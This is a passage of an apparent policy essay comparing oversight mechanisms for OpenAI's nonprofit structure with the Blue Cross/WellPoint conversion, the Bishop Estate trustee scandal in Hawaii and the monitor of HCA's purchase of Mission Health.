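In June 1997 the HealthCare Foundation owned about 43 per cent of WellPoint, a much larger share than the OpenAI Foundation has in OpenAI Group. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which licenses the Blue Cross name, would let WellPoint keep using it only if the company stayed independent of its largest shareholder. The foundation therefore agreed to a voting trust, in which a trustee holds and votes the shares while the owner keeps the dividends and the right to sell. The California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) sets out the terms and updates an agreement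 of 20 May 1996.

Until May 1999 the foundation could keep shares with up to half of WellPoint's votes outside the trust. It held 43 per cent, so it did not yet have to deposit any shares. In May 1999 the limit fell to 20 per cent, and in May 2001 to the association's general cap on ownership. If the foundation had sold none of its shares by May 1999, it would have had to hand more than half of them to the trustee.

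The trustee, Wilmington Trust Company, had almost no discretion. In elections for directors, it had to support the candidates nominated under the company's own procedures. On most other questions, it had to split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. It also had to vote against changing the bylaws or removing a director unless WellPoint's board agreed or the other shareholders had found fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse. It could not nominate anyone or call a shareholders' meeting.

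The foundation could tell the trustee to sell at any time, and WellPoint Health Networks' *Amended and Restated Registration Rights Agreement* (1997) dealt with registering the foundation's shares for sale. The foundation had good reason to sell, because deposited shares brought in money but no influence. The voting trust agreement records that the foundation wanted its investment "to be as valuable as possible", which is a natural aim for a charity about to sell its shares but would be an awkward one for a monitor. If WellPoint had raised premiums sharply or turned away sick customers, the foundation could have paid for clinics to help the people affected, but it could not have used the deposited shares to make the company stop.

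State regulators continued to supervise the insurer. When the Indiana insurer Anthem took over WellPoint in 2004, California's Department of Managed Health Care had to approve the deal, according to KFF Health News' *Shareholders Approve Anthem-WellPoint Merger*, and the state's insurance commissioner could refuse to let Anthem acquire the licence for Blue Cross of California. This supervision made it less risky to give up control of a health insurer, but California has no comparable department that licenses AI laboratories.

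### The petition to the attorney general

On 9 April 2025 the leaders of about 60 charities, foundations and unions asked Rob Bonta to apply the lesson of the 1990s health conversions to OpenAI. They included the heads of The California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, which both grew out of such conversions. Economic Security Project also signed. It later published the EyesOnOpenAI coalition's letter to Bonta, and the petition appears to be an early step in the coalition's campaign.

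Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the charity would have given up control, held shares in the new company and run programmes in health care, education and science. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that OpenAI's assets were irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose, and that the 2019 transfer of staff and technology to a business was acceptable only because the charity's board stayed in charge. The signatories took Sam Altman's return in November 2023 as proof that the board could not use its power when investors and employees objected. They concluded that a board that could not protect the assets, and was now prepared to give up control, should not keep them.

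They also argued that the internal affairs doctrine did not stop California from acting. They cited *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California appeals court decision, for the principle that another state's law can apply when that state has a more significant relationship to the matter, and OpenAI had built up its assets in California.

The signatories asked Bonta to investigate with forensic accountants, sue to halt the restructuring, and move all the charitable assets to one or more charities "fully independent of OpenAI". They wanted the assets valued at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount a group led by Elon Musk had offered in February 2025. Because buyers pay more for shares that let them run a business, the signatories also wanted the valuation to include the charity's right to control the company, which would in effect pay the public for the control the charity was about to lose.

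The EyesOnOpenAI coalition later went further, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, and asked that a separate nonprofit receive the assets after an accurate valuation. Its board would be chosen through a transparent process, and permanent accountability measures would keep it independent. The board would have authority to monitor OpenAI's commercial operations and enforce oversight. The magazine describes the assets as those "unrelated to its commercial operations". Read literally, this excludes the stake in the business, which is nearly everything the charity owns, so the coalition probably meant something broader.

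### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on 15 May 2025, ten days after announcing that the charity would keep control after all. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the comparison with health insurers "misses the mark" because nobody was proposing to convert the nonprofit. It argued that there was nothing to value because control was not changing hands, and that Musk's offer was a sham in any case. It added that the actions of the 1990s had relied on statutes about health facilities that did not apply to OpenAI.

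The lawyers also denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets. They said the charity had exchanged its technology for an equity stake in 2019, at a price supported by an independent valuation, and still owned that stake. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser, and called the suggestion that employees had supported Altman for the money "outrageous". While they were cooperating with both attorneys general, they declined to argue about whether Californian or Delaware law applied.

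OpenAI was also connected to the 1990s settlement through a commission that advised it on its charitable work. The commission's convener, Daniel Zingale, had been a senior vice president of The California Endowment, and its members included Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the foundation. Advisers to OpenAI and petitioners against it therefore came from the same foundation.

### How far the comparison holds

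OpenAI's answer that there was no conversion is weaker than it looks, because Blue Cross gave the same answer in 1993. It too had a nonprofit at the top, outside investors in its subsidiary, and largely the same people running both. Even legislators who thought the arrangement was legal believed the public was losing out, and Blue Cross eventually handed over the whole value of its stake. OpenAI had a stronger legal case, however, because the state's conversion rules for health plans gave Mendoza a clear measure of what Blue Cross owed, while Bonta had no such rule for AI companies. He would have had to persuade a court on general principles of charitable trust, with no precedent of this size.

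A larger difference is that OpenAI's mission is about its own technology. Blue Cross's payment was meant to compensate Californians for lost taxes, and health grants are a sensible substitute for a nonprofit insurer. A rich charity with no power over OpenAI's laboratory could pay for safety research, independent testing or work on AI policy, but it could not delay a model's release.

A case the signatories relied on raises a related problem. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a Californian appeal court ruled that a hospital's assets could not fund clinics, however worthwhile the clinics were. By the same reasoning, a new charity would have to spend OpenAI's money on making AGI benefit humanity, and general grants to Californian communities would be hard to justify. The petition asked for recipients with a record of advancing that purpose, but few existing charities could show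 that they were able to spend $100 billion on AI.

### Money or control

The signatories of the April petition mostly asked for money. They wanted the price to include the value of control, but the new charity would not necessarily have been able to direct OpenAI after the transfer. By the summer, when OpenAI had promised to keep its existing charity in control, the coalition wanted both an independent endowment and a power of oversight. The table compares these demands with the 1990s settlement and with what the attorneys general obtained in October 2025.

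| | Blue Cross charities | Coalition's requests | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | About $3.2 billion in cash and shares | At least $97.4 billion, independently valued | 26 per cent of the company, worth $130 billion in October 2025 |
| Board | Under the 1995 plan, 11 of the grantmaker's 20 directors would be new | Fully independent, with an open selection process | By September 2026, two of 11 directors did not sit on the company's board |
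| Power over the company | Some votes, which shrank on a timetable | Authority to monitor commercial work and enforce oversight | Appoints the directors and can halt a release on safety grounds |

The Foundation's stake was worth about a third more than the petition's minimum. OpenAI's value had risen since Musk's offer, so this does not show that the price was fair, though Delaware's attorney general did have her own financial adviser. The Foundation has far more power than the Blue Cross charities ever did. The coalition got the least of what it wanted on board independence. Even the Blue Cross plan, which let nine of the insurer's people stay on, gave newcomers a majority of the seats.

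A separate charity would have had some advantages as a monitor even without control. Its income would not depend on a legislature, a dependence that weakened Ramarao's proposed state board. If it held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group in ordinary shares, it could sue under Delaware's 2 per cent rule. Unlike the dual directors, its directors would not be judging their own decisions. But it would have to win its lawsuit under a standard very lenient to OpenAI's directors, and it would get richer as OpenAI grew unless it sold its shares. Owning shares would not let it inspect OpenAI's work, so that power would have to come from a contract or the company's certificate. The Blue Cross charities had no such power, and neither request explained how the new charity would get it. The same problem arises wherever a charity receives the proceeds and someone else runs the business, as with the trust that received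 the sale price of Mission Health, a North Carolina hospital system.

The charity could keep control of OpenAI even with a separate board, however. A charity with its own independent directors could hold both the ordinary shares and the special shares that appoint OpenAI's board. It would probably lose some of the informal access that dual directors have. Employees and investors resisted the board in 2023, and they might resist a board of strangers even more strongly. The arrangement would also have been harder to sell to investors, some of whom had already declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual structure, according to OpenAI. The attorneys general could have pressed for an independent charity board while OpenAI still needed their consent, but they settled for much less.

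## Court-appointed reviewers at Kamehameha Schools

A separate charity with an independent board would still need someone to check the board. In Hawaii, the probate court, which supervises wills and trusts, does this for the Bishop Estate, the charitable trust that funds Kamehameha Schools, a private school system for Hawaiian children. The court appoints an outside lawyer, called a master, to examine the trustees' accounts and report to the judge. In the 1980s and 1990s, several masters gave the trustees much the same advice, with little result, and in 1999 all five trustees lost their posts in a scandal.

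### The trust and its trustees

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a member of the Hawaiian royal family, died in 1884 and left her land in trust to found and maintain the schools. The land covered more than 378,000 acres, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006). By 1993 the trust was worth about $6 billion, more than Harvard's endowment, Education Week (1993) reported. In her will, the princess provided for five trustees and asked the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to fill vacancies. She also required the trustees to account to the chief justice every year and to publish a list of their investments in a Honolulu newspaper.

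The Hawaii Supreme Court justices said they acted as private individuals, not as a court, when they chose the trustees of Kamehameha Schools. *Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997), written by five prominent Hawaii residents, called this distinction "a dodge". The estate had been before the Supreme Court at least 18 times in 13 years, so the justices were likely to judge cases involving people they had picked. The trustees in 1997 included a former speaker of the state House and a former president of the Senate.

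In 1994, the justices asked a panel of community leaders to suggest names for a vacancy, rejected all five, and chose a confidant of John Waihee, the governor who had appointed all of the justices. Gladys Brandt, who had chaired the panel, and her co-authors on the essay believed that the justices had wanted Waihee himself. Brandt's role makes the essay's account of the meeting first-hand, but the justices' motives are the co-authors' inference.

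The will did not mention trustee pay. A state law allowed trustees to take commissions based largely on the trust's income, and the trustees calculated the amount themselves. Each received about $843,109 in the 1996 fiscal year, according to *Report rekindles calls for trustee resignations* (Daysog, 1997). A lawyer for students and alumni argued that the formula encouraged trustees to take risks with the schools' money to raise their own income.

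### What a master can do

Colbert Matsumoto, a Honolulu lawyer whom the court appointed as master in 1996, set out the rules for the role in *Master's Report on the One Hundred Ninth Annual Account of the Trustees* (Matsumoto, 1997). A master has "unlimited access" to the trust's books, records and minutes, except those protected by legal privilege, and may interview any employee. The master reviews how the trustees run the trust as well as the accuracy of their accounts, and every interested party receives the report. Matsumoto also hired an accountant and a leading professor of trust law. Neither California's agreement with OpenAI nor Anthropic's trust gives anyone such broad access.

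A master's recommendations have no force until the judge adopts them. In 1985, the master George Hong reported that the trustees were spending too little of their accumulated income on education and needed a long-range plan. The table gives Matsumoto's account of what happened when later masters repeated this advice.

| Report | Master | Advice | The court's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | William Dodd | A strategic and financial plan was "critical" | Ordered the trustees to show their current plan to future masters |
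| 1992 | James Duffy | A plan linking investment income to spending on education | Said it would wait for the trustees to finish their plan |
| 1993 | James Duffy | Follow up as soon as possible | Noted the trustees' assurance that work was under way |
| 1995 | Benjamin Matsubara | A plan that made clear who was responsible for results | Ordered the trustees to include this in their plan |

The trustees had still not adopted the plan by the end of June 1997. In August they showed Matsumoto a document that they said met the earlier orders, but he found that it contained no investment strategy tied to the schools' goals. Another master, Michael Hong, had recommended creating the post of chief executive in his review of the 1985 fiscal year. Kamehameha Schools later acknowledged in an annual report that it created the post only as part of its settlement with the Internal Revenue Service at the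 end of the 1990s.

The judges' orders on the plan set no deadline and no penalty, and the trustees could always say that they were working on it. The masters changed every year or two, whereas the trustees had no fixed terms. The 1997 essay quotes Duffy as saying that trustees "can simply outlast any master". The reviews also ran late. Matsumoto's report on the year that ended in June 1994 reached the court in November 1997, more than three years later.

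### The essay and the master's report

Students, teachers and alumni began protesting in May 1997 about how one trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, was running the schools. On 9 August the Honolulu Star-Bulletin published "Broken Trust", whose authors included a serving federal judge, a retired state judge, a priest and a law professor. It accused trustees of mixing their own investments with the estate's, most notably in a Texas gas venture in which the estate risked $85 million. It also argued that trustees had been chosen for political reasons. Three days later Governor Ben Cayetano opened an investigation.

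"Broken Trust" relied largely on facts that were already public, including the missing strategic plan and $44 million of troubled investments described in the masters' published reports. The reports had no effect, and the state attorney general, who could have sued at any time, had never tried to sanction or remove a trustee. The same facts became a political problem for the governor, who appointed the attorney general, when five well-known people published them in the essay. The five did not think the existing review could hold trustees to account, and they asked the legislature to fund an independent watchdog for all of Hawaii's charitable trusts.

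Matsumoto's report followed in November. He put the estate's losses and loss reserves for fiscal 1994 at $264.1 million, more than two and a half times the schools' annual budget, and warned of another $1.9 billion in possible losses that the accounts did not show. Spending on the schools had fallen from 41.2 per cent of the trust's expenses in 1994 to 37 per cent the next year. The estate replied that gains had outpaced losses by three to one and that its holdings had returned about 15 per cent a year for nearly two decades. That was a reasonable reply about the losses, and Matsumoto himself wrote that a single year's result is only a snapshot. But he had also found that the estate did not follow standard accounting rules, which made the 15 per cent figure hard to check.

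Matsumoto had unlimited access on paper, but it was quite limited in practice. The trustees let him take almost nothing out of their offices, restricted copying, and insisted on knowing whom he interviewed. They refused to let his accountant see the auditors' working papers. Some employees would not talk to him, even after the estate promised they would face no liability. He learned the terms of one hotel lease only by reading a Supreme Court decision in someone else's tax case. He wrote that the experience was like "reviewing the CIA's finances". Earlier masters told him they had not faced such restrictions, so the trustees seem to have tightened them when the scrutiny became serious.

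The trustees questioned whether Matsumoto was neutral. Henry Peters, the trustee who oversaw investments, said Matsumoto "fell short" of being professional (Daysog, 1997, *Peters criticizes estate's master*), and the estate bought newspaper advertisements to answer him. The trustees had some grounds for doubt, since Matsumoto wrote that he had kept the public controversy in mind during his review, and his adviser on trust law, Edward Halbach, had criticised the estate in "Broken Trust". These concerns don't affect the accounting findings, but a monitor who expects a dispute would do better to hire advisers who have not taken a side.

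### How the trustees lost their posts

In December 1997, four of the five Supreme Court justices gave up their power to choose trustees. That month Patrick Yim, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to look into the schools, filed a report that held Lindsey responsible for much of the low morale. According to Education Week (1998), the report persuaded two of her fellow trustees, Gerard Jervis and Oswald Stender, to ask the court to remove her. After a five-month trial, a judge permanently removed her on 6 May 1999, nearly a year and a half after the report. Jervis and Stender could bring the case because trustees, like the directors of a Californian charity, can sue their colleagues.

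Hawaii's attorney general, Margery Bronster, asked the court in September 1998 to remove Lindsey, Peters and Richard Wong. While that case was pending, she and Matsumoto negotiated a settlement with the trustees over his recommendations. In October all five trustees agreed, in a document that became a court order, to hire a chief executive within 180 days under a court-approved management system. They missed the 31 March 1999 deadline, and the judge refused to extend it.

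The IRS had been auditing the estate for several years. In January 1999 it sent the estate a list of problems, many of which concerned the trustees' own conduct. Matsumoto told the court that the trustees had a conflict of interest, and Judge Kevin Chang agreed. Chang barred them from handling the audit and appointed five temporary trustees to deal with it. In April the IRS told the temporary trustees that it would negotiate only if all five regular trustees resigned or were removed, and that it would otherwise move to revoke the trust's tax exemption.

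On 7 May, ten days after the panel reported this to the court, Chang removed four trustees and accepted Stender's resignation. *Order Regarding Order to Show Cause Regarding Special Purpose Trustees' Report* (Chang, 1999) gives two main reasons. The four had broken their duty by refusing to step down when staying would endanger the exemption, and they had knowingly ignored the agreement to hire a chief executive. The day before the hearing, they had voted to offer the job on an interim basis to someone not on their own recruiter's list.

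The removals were temporary at first. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) reported that in August Judge Colleen Hirai granted the attorney general's request to keep Peters and Wong out of office longer because they had broken court orders against accumulating the trust's income. *Master's First Supplemental Report* (Matsumoto, 1998) had covered the accumulated income. By the end of 1999, all five trustees had resigned or been permanently removed.

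The IRS had the most influence on when the trustees left. The attorney general's petition had been in court for eight months without removing anyone, and a judge had refused in February 1998 to put an administrator in charge of the estate. But the IRS could not dismiss a trustee, and it needed a judge who had already separated the trustees from the audit, which he had done on the master's advice. The broken deadline also gave Chang a reason for removal that did not depend on the tax dispute. I would give the essay most of the credit for starting the process and the IRS most of it for finishing, while the master supplied much of the evidence and legal groundwork in between.

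### The tax exemption as a sanction

The temporary trustees estimated that losing the tax exemption would cost the estate $750 million, Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) reported. The schools would have borne that cost, while the trustees who caused the problem would have paid none of it directly. This is the sanction's main defect and the reason the IRS rarely wants to carry it out. It worked as a threat because trustees must protect the trust's assets. Once the IRS refused to negotiate unless the incumbent trustees left, staying in office was itself a breach of duty, and the judge did not have to decide whether every older accusation was true.

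Wong and Peters argued that new trustees would need at least a year to understand the estate and that removing the existing ones would do more harm than good. Chang thought the disruption would be temporary. The trust kept its tax exemption by paying more than $9 million and accepting five years of close IRS oversight, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bishop Estate to Pay IRS $9-Million but Retain Its Tax-Exempt Status* (1999). A separate claim for $165 million was still open in January 2000.

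Congress had already created a more targeted penalty in 1996, when it let the IRS make individuals repay excessive benefits from a charity. "Broken Trust" reports that the estate had paid a Washington law firm millions of dollars, mostly to lobby against that law. Matsumoto pointed out that the law was good for the estate because it made revocation of its tax exemption less likely.

The trustees also used the charity's money to resist the investigations. A lawyer named Richards, who reviewed their legal bills for the court, wrote that they had tried "to obstruct the legal process" by using so many lawyers and arguments that their opponents would give up. He recommended that they repay $5 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ousted Trustees Should Repay $5-Million to Hawaiian Trust, Report Says*. In October 2000 an insurer was due to pay $25 million to settle the attorney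 general's case against them. A monitor at a company as rich as OpenAI should expect similar resistance, and it would help to decide in advance who pays each side's lawyers.

### How the court chooses and pays trustees now

After the justices stopped choosing trustees, the probate court adopted a new selection procedure in January 2000, designed by Matsubara, the 1995 master. The court appoints a screening committee of at least seven people, who advertise the post, interview candidates and name three finalists. The public can comment on the finalists before the judge makes an independent choice. The court had used the procedure eleven times by February 2025, when it approved a revised version (Hawaii First Circuit Court, *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection*, 2025).

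The trustees had asked for the review and wanted terms of up to fifteen years. The judge kept the limit at five years, with one possible reappointment. By 2017, the court had turned down at least one trustee's request for reappointment. The judge also ruled that serving trustees and the chief executive could not sit on the screening committee, because the princess's will gave them no part in choosing successors. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, elect their own successors.

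Some alumni still object to the process, Civil Beat reported. They want beneficiaries to run it, the schools to handle it largely in-house, and someone other than the judge to make the final choice. Their complaint has some merit, since a judge is not accountable to Hawaiian families. The court answered that a committee limited to one group would exclude qualified people. An in-house process would also undo part of the reform by giving the organisation more influence over who supervises it.

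Trustees' pay fell sharply after 1996. The governor signed a law changing it in July 1998, and the court's masters now review proposed amounts. In 2009 a pay committee proposed $187,000 a year for most trustees, and the master, David Fairbanks, cut the figure by $22,000 because of the recession, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. The board's chair earned $207,000 around 2014, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, about a quarter of what an ordinary trustee received in 1996.

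### The master's review today

The court still appoints masters, and their reports now arrive sooner. The master's report on the year to June 2023 reached the court in December 2024, about 17 months after the year ended, compared with 40 months for Matsumoto's first report. It valued the trust's assets at about $11.2 billion. Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2000) reported that in October 2000, in their first review after the scandal, the masters thought the new planning process would help keep the trust faithful to the will.

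Masters now also advise on large decisions before the trustees carry them out. In July 2025 Matsubara recommended that the court approve the trust's expected $872 million contribution to the settlement of claims over the 2023 Maui wildfires, according to Civil Beat's *Maui Fires Settlement* (2025). The settlement needed the judge's approval to go ahead, but California has no such veto at OpenAI.

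Matsubara has advised the court on this trust on and off for three decades. His experience must be valuable, especially since the old trustees' best defence was to outlast the masters. But it also means that the same person has helped design the trustee selection procedure, review it and advise on the decisions of the trustees it produced. A court that relies on a few trusted lawyers would benefit from occasionally appointing an outsider.

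The judge controls the master's fee. *Broken Trust*, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's index of its coverage, includes a December 1998 headline, "Bishop Estate master's bill wins court approval". The money presumably comes from the trust. If so, the trustees cannot underfund the review, and the master does not depend on the legislature for money, unlike the board Ramarao proposed in California. Hawaii's attorney general also gained a unit that regulates charities, which the office traces back to "Broken Trust".

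### A reviewer who needs a judge

The masters had the access and expertise that critics want for OpenAI, but for years they made little difference, mainly because the judges accepted promises. The October 1998 order required a specific act by a set date, and the trustees had consented to it, so when they missed the deadline the judge had little left to interpret. OpenAI's agreement with California has a few similarly specific terms, such as the year allowed for finding another independent director, but its promise of "timely information" is closer to the orders about the strategic plan.

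The masters' reports had the most effect when other people could use them. The 1997 essay "Broken Trust" relied on them, newspapers printed Matsumoto's in full, and the attorney general and the judges built on his findings. If the masters had reported to the judge in confidence, "Broken Trust" would have had much less material to draw on. An AI company would have a stronger case for secrecy than a school trust, because some details of its models could help attackers or rivals. Those details could stay sealed, as the IRS's notices did in Hawaii, while the reviewer's conclusions became public.

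The reform left one problem that the essay "Broken Trust" had identified. "Broken Trust" argued that the justices had a personal stake in the trustees they picked, which made their rulings on the estate hard to trust. The probate court now picks the trustees, appoints the masters who review them and rules on the results, so a judge who finds that a trustee has failed may have to admit to a poor choice. The court's published reasons and the attorney general's right to respond reduce this risk, and the danger of political favours is surely smaller than it was. Still, it would be better for one judge to choose the trustees and another to review them.

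A master at OpenAI would need a court to report to. Hawaiian law requires trustees to file accounts with a judge every year, so the judge has a case open even if no one has complained. The OpenAI Foundation is a corporation, and no court reviews its conduct unless someone sues. California's pending lawsuit could allow a judge to appoint a reviewer, either in a final order or as part of a settlement. The reviewer would also have a harder job than Matsumoto, who could compare the trust's spending on its schools with its spending on administration. No similar figure shows whether a laboratory was right to release a model.

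## A paid monitor after a hospital sale

In 2019 HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, bought Mission Health, a nonprofit system in western North Carolina. Unlike in Hawaii, where the masters work for a judge, a charity hires a private firm to check on HCA, under a contract that HCA signed. Critics who want a funded monitor at OpenAI are asking for something similar.

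### The sale and its promises

Mission Health ran the 815-bed Mission Hospital in Asheville and five small rural hospitals. *Lessons Learned from HCA’s Purchase of Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina* (Hall, 2025) reports that the system was financially sound, but that its board doubted it could thrive alone for long, especially after it failed to negotiate higher payments from Blue Cross in 2017. Hall, a law professor at Wake Forest University, also points to the North Carolina legislature's decision in 2016 to end two decades of state supervision of Mission's finances. Mission Hospital provides almost 90 per cent of hospital care in its two nearest counties, so unhappy patients have few other places to go.

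Mission's board signed an agreement to sell to HCA in August 2018, and state law gave the attorney general, Josh Stein, a limited power to review the sale. He decided that HCA was paying a fair price, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023). The department's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein’s Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023) credits him with extending HCA's promises from 2024 to 2029 and with winning the right to enforce them. He also asked for an independent monitor. In January 2019 he announced that he did not object, and the sale closed at the end of the month.

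HCA made fifteen main promises. Some were about spending, such as building a 120-bed psychiatric hospital and replacing one of the rural hospitals. Others last for ten years. HCA must not sell or close the main facilities, must keep them in good standing with the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and must maintain a policy on care for patients who cannot pay. It also must not stop providing a list of services, including emergency and cancer care.

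The sale contract, an asset purchase agreement (APA), did not define "discontinue". Emails quoted in the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) show that Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted a general description that would preserve the hospital as people knew it, while HCA wanted a literal list. Paulus gave way and wrote that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal". During the state's review, a lawyer in Stein's office told colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels, and added, "That's not what the APA says". Stein approved the sale without changing the clause. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also does not define "safety and security".

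The $1.5 billion from the sale went to a new charity, the Dogwood Health Trust, which pays for health programmes in 18 counties. Dogwood has no stake in the hospitals, so its influence over HCA comes from the contract, which lets it sue if HCA breaks its promises. If Dogwood doesn't act within 40 days of a notice from the attorney general, he can sue on its behalf.

### How the monitor works

Dogwood chooses the monitor, with the consent of both HCA and the attorney general, and pays all its fees. The monitor's team must include someone with at least 12 years in hospital management who has never worked for Mission or HCA. Anyone else doing substantial work on the monitoring must not have worked for either in the past five years. These terms come from Affiliated Monitors' *Monitoring Report for Fifth Annual Compliance Review Cycle* (2024), the current monitor's first report.

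The work follows a yearly timetable:

1. By 30 April, HCA sends a report on its own compliance to Dogwood, the monitor, the attorney general and an advisory board.
2. The monitor reviews the report, asks HCA for more information and joins Dogwood on a tour of the hospitals.
3. Within 90 days of receiving HCA's report, Dogwood tells the attorney general whether it intends to notify HCA of possible breaches.
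4. The attorney general has 30 days to decide whether he agrees.

The monitor and a local advisory board must also both consent before HCA can drop a protected service at a rural hospital. At Mission Hospital, the decision belongs to an advisory board with four members from Dogwood and four from HCA, and a majority of each group must agree. In 2023 this board met for 43 minutes to receive HCA's report, and the rural boards' meetings lasted 15 to 45 minutes. Boards that meet so briefly can approve or reject a formal request, but they are unlikely to notice a service getting worse.

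The contract did not require the monitor to hold public meetings, but Dogwood added them to the job in 2024. Affiliated Monitors held six meetings that June, streamed them online, and met mayors and ambulance crews. It also set up a website and planned a 24-hour hotline. The firm passes individual complaints to the state or federal agency that can handle them, since it cannot order HCA to change how it treats anyone.

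### Four years without a finding

The first monitor, Gibbins Advisors, served until early 2024. It held community meetings in January and February 2020, and *Narrative Accounts of Patient Care at HCA Mission from Professionals and Patients* (2024) collects complaints made there. That winter, seven state and local leaders published an open letter accusing HCA of cutting charity care and staff. In late 2023, more than 100 local doctors, including seven former members of Mission's board, signed another.

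Gibbins never reported a potential breach. In July 2024, its successor made the first such finding since the sale, according to WUNC's *New independent monitor finds HCA in potential noncompliance at Mission* (2024). Inspectors later traced dangerous incidents in the emergency department back to April 2022, when Gibbins was the monitor, though Gibbins could fairly have said that its job was to check a contract and that HCA had not closed the department.

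Gibbins also accepted HCA's view that a 2020 change to the charity care policy needed no approval because it did not reduce patients' access to care. That view might have been right, but HCA's annual report said there had been no revisions. The public also could not easily check the first monitor's work, because each of its reports contained material that HCA had marked as confidential.

### The second monitor's reports

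Dogwood asked firms to apply for the job in January 2024 and hired Affiliated Monitors, based in Boston, in April. During the handover, the old monitor's website went down, and reporters had to file a public records request to get HCA's annual report, according to Mountain Xpress' *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*. A Mission spokesperson said the report showed that the company met or exceeded its commitments.

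The new firm had trouble getting information. Dogwood sent HCA the first list of questions on 5 March, and the answers arrived 80 days later, seven weeks before the monitor finished its report. Every page of the answers carried the footer "For Discussion Purposes Only – Subject to Change", which HCA removed when the monitor asked about it. The head of HCA's North Carolina division had offered to name staff to interview but did not do so. HCA arranged one interview, on charity care.

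HCA stated in its annual report that its charity care policy had not changed in 2023, and the division's president repeated this in person on 19 June. The monitor kept asking for a copy of the current policy. Two days later HCA sent one and admitted that it had revised the policy in the spring of 2023. The revision removed a rule against placing liens (legal claims for unpaid bills) on homes and other property worth less than $300,000. HCA said that it no longer placed liens on any property, so patients had lost nothing. The monitor disagreed because the written protection was gone, and reported a potential breach.

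The monitor reported two other potential breaches in 2023. It thought HCA had failed to keep Mission Hospital in good standing with Medicare and Medicaid, and it questioned the reductions in emergency and cancer care. It relied heavily on a state inspection and a lawsuit the attorney general had already filed when it assessed those reductions. It concluded a court was the best place to settle the dispute, so it added little new evidence on the issue patients cared about most.

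The monitor raised the same three issues for 2024, according to WUNC's *Latest HCA oversight report highlights outstanding Mission ER, oncology care issues* (2025). That year it also complained that delays and secrecy had seriously undermined accountability, according to Carolina Public Press. For 2025 it found two potential breaches, involving a new federal safety finding and reduced services, including the end of an industrial rehabilitation programme (WHQR's *Judge allows NC attorney general’s lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026)).

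Gerald Coyne, who leads the monitor's team, said HCA had "just declined to produce" material in some areas and that his team had found ways around this (Clifford, 2026). HCA's spokesperson said Mission had provided every document the monitor requested. Julie Mayfield, a state senator who leads a campaign to replace HCA with a nonprofit owner, called the latest findings "old news" for most people. She is a committed opponent of HCA, but the repeated findings support her. The monitor can report the same problem every year, and HCA pays no penalty unless someone wins in court.

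### What federal inspectors found

Hospitals that treat Medicare and Medicaid patients must meet federal safety standards, and state inspectors check them on behalf of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). In December 2023 inspectors reported that patients in Mission's emergency department were in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious finding they can make. Nurses had failed to accept patients on arrival, which delayed assessments and tests, and the hospital had not ensured that qualified staff were available.

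On 1 February 2024 CMS gave Mission 23 days to remove the danger or lose its Medicare funding. CMS accepted the hospital's plan to correct the problems. The inspectors got a response within weeks because they could threaten a large part of the hospital's income. Cutting off that funding would have hurt the people the rules protect, since the region has no comparable hospital. The threat to the Hawaiian schools' tax exemption had the same problem.

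The improvements did not last. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *AG Jackson Wins Key Arguments as HCA/Mission Hospital Case Proceeds to Trial* (2026) reports four findings of immediate jeopardy in five years, most recently in January 2026. In March 2026 the state's health department still allowed Mission to add 95 beds, according to Asheville Daily Planet's *Despite citations, Mission Hospital wins OK for $198M expansion*. More beds may relieve the crowding that contributes to the problem, but the decision also shows that parts of a state government can send a company very different messages.

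### What the monitor could and could not check

The monitor did best with promises it could check against a number, a document or someone else's formal finding. Much of what angered people in Asheville was outside the promises it was monitoring.

| Subject | What HCA promised | What the monitor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Community donations | At least $750,000 a year | Confirm HCA's figure of $757,801 for 2023 and check the records for ten gifts |
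| Charity care policy | No change without approval, unless access stays at least as good or the law requires it | Compare the old and new texts |
| Medicare and Medicaid | Main hospitals stay "enrolled and in good standing" | Rely on the federal and state inspectors |
| Emergency and cancer care | "Shall not discontinue" | Report a potential breach and leave the meaning to a court |
| Long-term acute care | Keep the service for two years | Nothing after January 2021 |
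| Prices | No promise among the continuing obligations | Nothing |

HCA later closed the specialty hospital that provided long-term acute care. Residents asked the state whether the closure broke the contract, but the promise to keep the hospital open had expired, as *Mission Tries to Retain Beds It Gave up* explains. Local governments sued HCA over prices, alleging that it had abused its dominant position, and Fierce Healthcare's *HCA Healthcare, Mission Health settle counties, cities' antitrust allegations* reported a settlement. In a separate case, a judge refused to let plaintiffs sue as a class, according to North Carolina Health News' *Antitrust lawsuit against Mission, HCA hits roadblock* (2026).

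Buncombe County, which includes Asheville, claimed $3 million for the time ambulance crews had to spend waiting at the hospital with their patients. The court would not let it join the attorney general's case (WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024)). The county was a victim of the alleged breach, but the contract gave it no right to enforce the promises.

The sale also brought benefits. Hall's overall account is critical of HCA, but he credits it with completing large building projects, managing the hospital well through the pandemic, and adding substantial local tax revenue. Dogwood would not exist without the sale. Hall's funder also pays for a law firm that is suing HCA, but he says the funder had no influence on his research.

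### The attorney general's lawsuit

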